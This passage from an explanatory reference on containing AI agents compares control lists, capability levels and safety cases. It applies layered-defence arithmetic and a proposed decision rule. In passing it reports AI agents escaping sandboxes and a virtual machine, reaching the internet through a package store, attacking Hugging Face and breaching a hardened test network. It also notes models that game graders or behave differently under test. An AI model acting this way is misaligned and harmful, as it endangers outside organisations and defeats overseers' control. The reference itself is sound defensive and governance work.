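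The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication, as one way to ease its concerns. Such clauses seem a mistake, because companies would be most tempted to withdraw after the worst findings, and readers would then see mainly the favourable reports. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and the two early assessments are too small a sample to show that embedded evaluation prevents incidents.

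A company with ordinary agents could borrow the idea on a smaller scale. It might give an outside tester a normal employee's account for a week, along with the register of agents and the monitoring logs, and let the tester choose which agents to examine. The tester should also choose the week, because staff who know the date can close exceptions and replace old credentials just before the test.

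## Deciding how much containment is enough

Ten thousand test runs without a containment failure put an upper bound on the failure rate, but someone still has to decide whether that bound is low enough. Organisations set this threshold in three main ways: by working through a fixed list of controls, by matching safeguards to levels of capability and possible harm, or by writing a safety case for one system in one setting.

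| | Who judges | What counts as evidence | How an organisation can meet it only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | An auditor, or the organisation itself | Proof that each listed control exists | It has every control, but the agent uses a route that the list omits |
| Levels | Usually the developer's own evaluators and managers | Tests of what the model can do, and a description of the matching safeguards | The tests underestimate the model, or the safeguards don't cover every place it runs |
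| Safety case | Reviewers who can reject the argument | Anything that supports a step of the argument, such as test results, logs or a design analysis | The argument describes a system that differs from the one in use |

### NIST's planned lists for agents

US government agencies and many companies already work from NIST's SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST plans to adapt it to AI through "overlays". *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the writers of an overlay select the controls that matter for one kind of system, modify or add to them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, organisations following the catalogue must review users' privileges but can choose how often. An overlay for agents could require a review before every change of model, which would have made the AI Security Institute (AISI) reconsider its agents' open internet access.

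NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The multi-agent overlay is a good idea, because a list written for one agent at a time probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's message board.

NIST has not yet drafted either agent overlay. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026, but the outline covers predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. In late October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed. Its only announcement since January was a new name, which follows an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

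Organisations can use the general catalogue in the meantime. Lists help them catch things they have overlooked, such as the old kernel on OpenAI's host machine, and an auditor who knows little about AI can check most of the items. Lists are much weaker against an agent that looks for weaknesses they do not cover. In July, OpenAI could truthfully have ticked off network isolation, access credentials, security monitoring and on-call staff, but few lists would have included the package store's own route to the internet.

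An organisation can make a list of controls harder to satisfy on paper by having each item state a test result instead of the presence of a control. For example, "The sandbox has a firewall" would become "A forbidden request from inside the sandbox failed this morning". This stops a misconfigured control from counting as a working one, but it doesn't identify controls missing from the list.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level and the August pause

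A fixed list also sets the same requirements for an agent that formats spreadsheets as for one that can find zero-days. Levels avoid this by requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in 2023, has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks from them. A model also counts as Critical if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

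On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met this definition, though it had not shown that Astra did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, also allows the company to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't exclude the possibility. Under the framework, OpenAI regards what a model achieves in one round of testing as the least the model can do. Both rules are sensible, because failing to find an ability in testing doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

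OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

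This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A threshold written years earlier had led the company to delay its most valuable work before the model in question had attacked anyone, which is a better result than most voluntary policies achieve. It is hard to know how much credit the threshold deserves, though. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but its announcement gave the incident and Astra's abilities as the reasons for urgency.

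The incident also exposed a gap in the levels. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, yet Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Critical definition concerns well-defended targets. An agent can do serious harm long before it can defeat those, if it finds an exposed token or an unpatched machine. OpenAI's governance framework also mainly covers released models, and only some risks from models the company uses internally. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

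OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the top level. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a Critical rating and safeguards it considered sufficient. The company therefore decided which level the model had reached, what that level required and when it had met the requirement.

### RAND's levels for a different intruder

RAND, an American research organisation, published a better-known set of five levels in 2024. They cover the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third should also stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. The fourth should stop routine operations by the intelligence services of the most capable states, and the fifth should stop those services even when the weights are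 one of their top priorities.

These levels rank the people who might steal a model. An agent starts inside the company's systems, with a credential from its owner and standing permission to run code. A company could protect its weights extremely well and still let an agent attack outsiders through a package registry, because the attack wouldn't involve stealing anything from the company.

Some protections against weight theft also help contain agents. For example, strict limits on outgoing traffic make it hard for a thief to copy the weights and for an agent to reach the internet. But RAND described its attackers partly by their staff, time and money, which are poor guides to an agent's ability. In a November test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network at a median cost of $168. A company that wants to use RAND's levels for containment should therefore check whether each protection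 would still work against an attacker already running code on the company's machines.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's September guidelines

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged AI companies to produce and share them, and suggested that governments might eventually use them to check compliance with regulation.

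A safety case starts with a claim and works down to evidence. For the coding agent that fixes bugs in an internal application, the main claim might be that it can't change the live application unless a person has reviewed the change. Two smaller claims could support this: the agent's virtual machine (VM) has no route to the live application, and the build system holds back the agent's changes until someone approves them. A dated connection test would support the first, and a failed attempt to release an unreviewed change would support the second. The case should also name anything that would invalidate it, such as a new connector.

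OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September set out what the safety documentation for a frontier training run should contain. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail.

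The documentation has to cover three kinds of safeguard. For alignment, staff and automated tools should check the training data and the graders, and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They should also track whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. For containment, the team has to protect the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it with several layers of security, which testers attack continuously. It must also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. For monitoring, the system should catch nearly all known kinds of misalignment, and training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

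That last rule would not have helped on 20 September, when a person acknowledged the alert promptly but the run continued. A better rule would pause the run unless somebody shows in time that the alert is false.

During the review, a colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

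Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check that it is true. The company also needs a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a discovery, such as a new software flaw, undermines the argument. This plan is probably the most valuable requirement for containment, because without it an approval would stand until someone remembered to review it.

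After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. Employees can ask to see the original transcripts and samples from the model. OpenAI says it will notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation. At the end of September it was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

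A well-written case can still rest on a false premise. Before July, Anthropic could have written a convincing case that the agent in its hacking exercises couldn't attack a real company because it had no internet access. The reasoning would have been valid, but the agent did have internet access. A dissent report would have caught the mistake only if its author had asked who last tested the connection, and a good case should make that question easy to ask.

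### Why the threshold has to move

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier practice networks contained a weak path for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route in, and its builders had analysed the likely threats and submitted the design to a security review. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre carried out the review.

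| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not observed in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

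The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company. It also concerns only one network, so it doesn't show what share of hardened networks would be breached.

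The missing safeguards matter less for containment than for public misuse. Developers routinely turn them off in their own hacking tests, and filters that refuse users' dangerous requests may do little to stop an agent that starts attacking on its own. The missing security team matters more, because defenders would have had more than five hours even in the fastest run, and a company that could detect and halt an intruder within one hour might have stopped every run. Networks as secure as Zero Energy may therefore still delay an agent long enough to be useful, although they can't be relied on to keep it out.

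Suppose a company had built a similar network in the summer and tested it with Sol. The network would have passed every test, and the company could have approved it for agents on that basis. If the company had then replaced Sol with Astra in November without repeating the tests, its records would still have shown perfect results, although they applied only to Sol. Any threshold based on a test should therefore name the model used and expire when a more capable one arrives.

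### The arithmetic of layers

All three approaches recommend several layers of protection, and layers are very effective when they fail independently. Suppose an agent gets through each of three layers once in 100 runs. The chance that it gets through all three in the same run is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose the layers also share one fault, which opens all of them at once in one run out of 1,000. The total becomes about 1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Almost all the risk now comes from the shared fault. The difference is easier to appreciate for a company that runs 10,000 agent tasks a day:

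| Situation | Chance of complete failure in one run | Failures at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 100 days |
| The same layers with a shared fault | About 1 in 1,000 | Ten a day |
| The shared fault and a fourth layer that it also opens | About 1 in 1,000 | Ten a day |
| Three layers, with the shared fault half as common | About 1 in 2,000 | Five a day |
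| Three independent layers and a new model that beats each once in ten runs | 1 in 1,000 | Ten a day |

Adding a fourth layer adds almost no protection while the shared fault remains. An engineer would do better to look for what the layers share, such as an administrator's password, a configuration file, a kernel or a store of secrets. OpenAI's credential store, which also held some of the monitoring tool's secrets, was one such weakness.

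The last row shows why a new model can defeat a design that looked very safe. The model is ten times more likely to defeat each layer, which makes it a thousand times more likely to defeat all three. Layers can share a weakness to a more capable agent even if they have no software fault in common.

### A decision rule

The rule below combines blast radius, the agent's capability, the tested failure rate and the response time. It is this reference's own proposal, not a published standard, and nobody has tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents.

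1. Assume that the agent will one day misuse every permission it has. If the organisation could not accept the harm done before a halt takes effect, remove or narrow the permission.
2. Find out what the agent could break. If it can find zero-days, or nobody can rule that out, count a software barrier only if a model at least as capable has attacked it at length and failed.
3. Before looking at any test results, write down how often the organisation would accept a serious breach. Then check that runs × tested failure rate × chance that the halt comes too late is no higher than that number.
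4. Start again when the model, its access or its connections change.

When no test fails, the tested failure rate in the third step is the highest rate consistent with the results, which is about three divided by the number of tests, not zero. An organisation that hasn't rehearsed a halt should assume that every halt comes too late.

Here is the rule applied to three agents, with invented but plausible numbers:

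| | Office assistant | Coding agent | Frontier cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50,000 a year | 10,000 a year | 5,000 in one evaluation |
| Serious breach | A ruined folder and lost work | An unreviewed change to the live application | An attack on an outside organisation |
| Accepted frequency | Once a month | Once in ten years | Once in 1,000 such evaluations |
| Chance that the halt or repair comes too late | 1 in 10 | Assume always | Assume always |
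| Highest acceptable failure rate | About 1 in 417 runs | 1 in 100,000 runs | 1 in 5 million runs |
| Clean tests needed to show it directly | About 1,250 | 300,000 | 15 million |
| Decision | Run it, with drafts only and backups | Run it behind two separately tested barriers | Run it with no network link to the outside, or wait |

*The office assistant.* Twenty employees each give it ten tasks a day, 250 days a year. It reads their email, edits one shared folder and writes drafts that people send. It has no shell, so it has little opportunity to use any hacking ability its model has. Since it reads messages from strangers, the company should expect a prompt injection to succeed eventually. The first step already provides most of the protection, because the assistant can't send anything and a backup can restore the folder. A supplier could run 1,250 varied tests fairly cheaply. If the assistant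 sent email itself, the company would also have to check or delay the messages.

*The coding agent.* The company can test its two barriers separately, since nobody will run 300,000 tests for an internal bug-fixing tool. If it runs 3,000 tests of the VM and finds no failures, the results support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. It could then place a tester outside the VM, as if the agent had already escaped, to try to get an unreviewed change into the live application. If 300 attempts all fail, the limit for that barrier is 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100,000 from only 3,300 tests.

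This works only if the barriers have no fault in common. An engineer has to check that by examining the design, because 3,300 tests would be unlikely to reveal a rare shared fault. It also depends on which model the company runs. GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an up-to-date VM, so a company that switched to a model of that kind could no longer rely on the first barrier. The second alone would allow as many as 100 serious breaches a year, a thousand times the number the company had accepted. The company would need another barrier, or a less capable model, before it continued.

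In the frontier cyber evaluation, the model can find zero-days, its safeguards are off and the possible victims never agreed to the risk. No realistic number of tests could show that the failure rate is as low as 1 in 5 million, and under the second step, the developer can't rely on software barriers that the model hasn't attacked. The developer can avoid much of the problem by putting the model, its tools and copies of its targets on dedicated machines with no connection to any other network. The main danger is then that a person connects the wrong cable or carries an infected file out, and staff can check for both. A fast automatic halt is still worth having, but the decision shouldn't depend on it.

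Neither of the summer's best-known cyber tests would have passed. AISI's agents had open internet access, which fails the first step. A single shared service separated OpenAI's agents from the internet, and nobody had tested that service by having comparable agents attack it.

### Invented probabilities

Many of the numbers in such a calculation are partly guesswork. An accepted frequency of once in ten years is a choice, and a different manager might choose once in fifty. Test runs are rarely as independent as the formulas require, and no one can measure how often a future agent will find an unknown flaw. People may also stop thinking once they have a precise-looking result.

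The rule is still useful when the answer isn't close. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, the coding agent misses its target by a factor of 1,000, and no reasonable change to the guesses would make it pass. If changing one guess by a factor of ten would reverse a decision, the organisation should treat the result as a failure and reduce the agent's access, which is usually easier than improving the estimate. Writing down the accepted frequency before the tests also makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result. None of these steps protects against a shared fault that nobody has thought of, which is the best reason to keep the blast radius small even when the calculation shows a wide safety margin.

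OpenAI's framework relies on a "holistic judgment" supported by test results. This makes the uncertainty clearer than a formula would, but outsiders can't easily tell when the judgement has become more lenient.

### Companies that judge themselves

A company that sets its own containment threshold has an interest in meeting it. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times, reports that two employees warned top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

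Better rules may not be enough to fix this. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, left and argued in October that the company's problem was its culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

The September guidelines give individuals more power to object, but everyone with a veto works for the company, and dissent reports are useful only if staff feel safe writing them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni doubt that staff still feel safe. The three wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after their dismissal from the company, where Wang had helped to lead work on safety cases. They deny acting outside their roles and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.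 The letter gives one side of a dispute, so it is limited evidence about the company's culture. Its main request, that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, would be reasonable whichever side is right.

Outside assessors can check the evidence, and some laws now require them. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for qualified independent evaluators, and that an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can't do much if that framework is too weak. Only a regulator or legislature can take the choice of what to require away from the company. OpenAI has asked for something similar. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability.

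In an ordinary business, someone who would bear the loss can decide how often that loss is acceptable. This could be the finance director for an invoice agent, or a customer whose data a coding agent can reach. The team that wants to deploy the agent can then try to stay within that limit.

### The cost of delay

Stopping to meet a containment threshold is expensive, and the breach it is meant to prevent might never have happened. Delay can harm security too, because the same models that can attack networks can find flaws for defenders to repair. A company that waits may also fall behind competitors that don't.

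OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about this in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its own most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differed. But each had applied its own standard to its own evidence, and readers had no common threshold for comparing them.

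No single company can solve the competitive part of the problem. A developer that waits while its rivals continue takes all the losses from waiting but removes only its own share of the risk. A threshold therefore probably has to apply to every developer at once if it is to hold under commercial pressure.

The rest of the loss is easier to reduce, because a company whose agent fails the test seldom has to stop using it altogether. If a coding agent fails, the company can remove its shell and its access to the build system, and let it suggest fixes as text for programmers to apply. The work would be slower while the company builds the second barrier, but many bugs would still get fixed.
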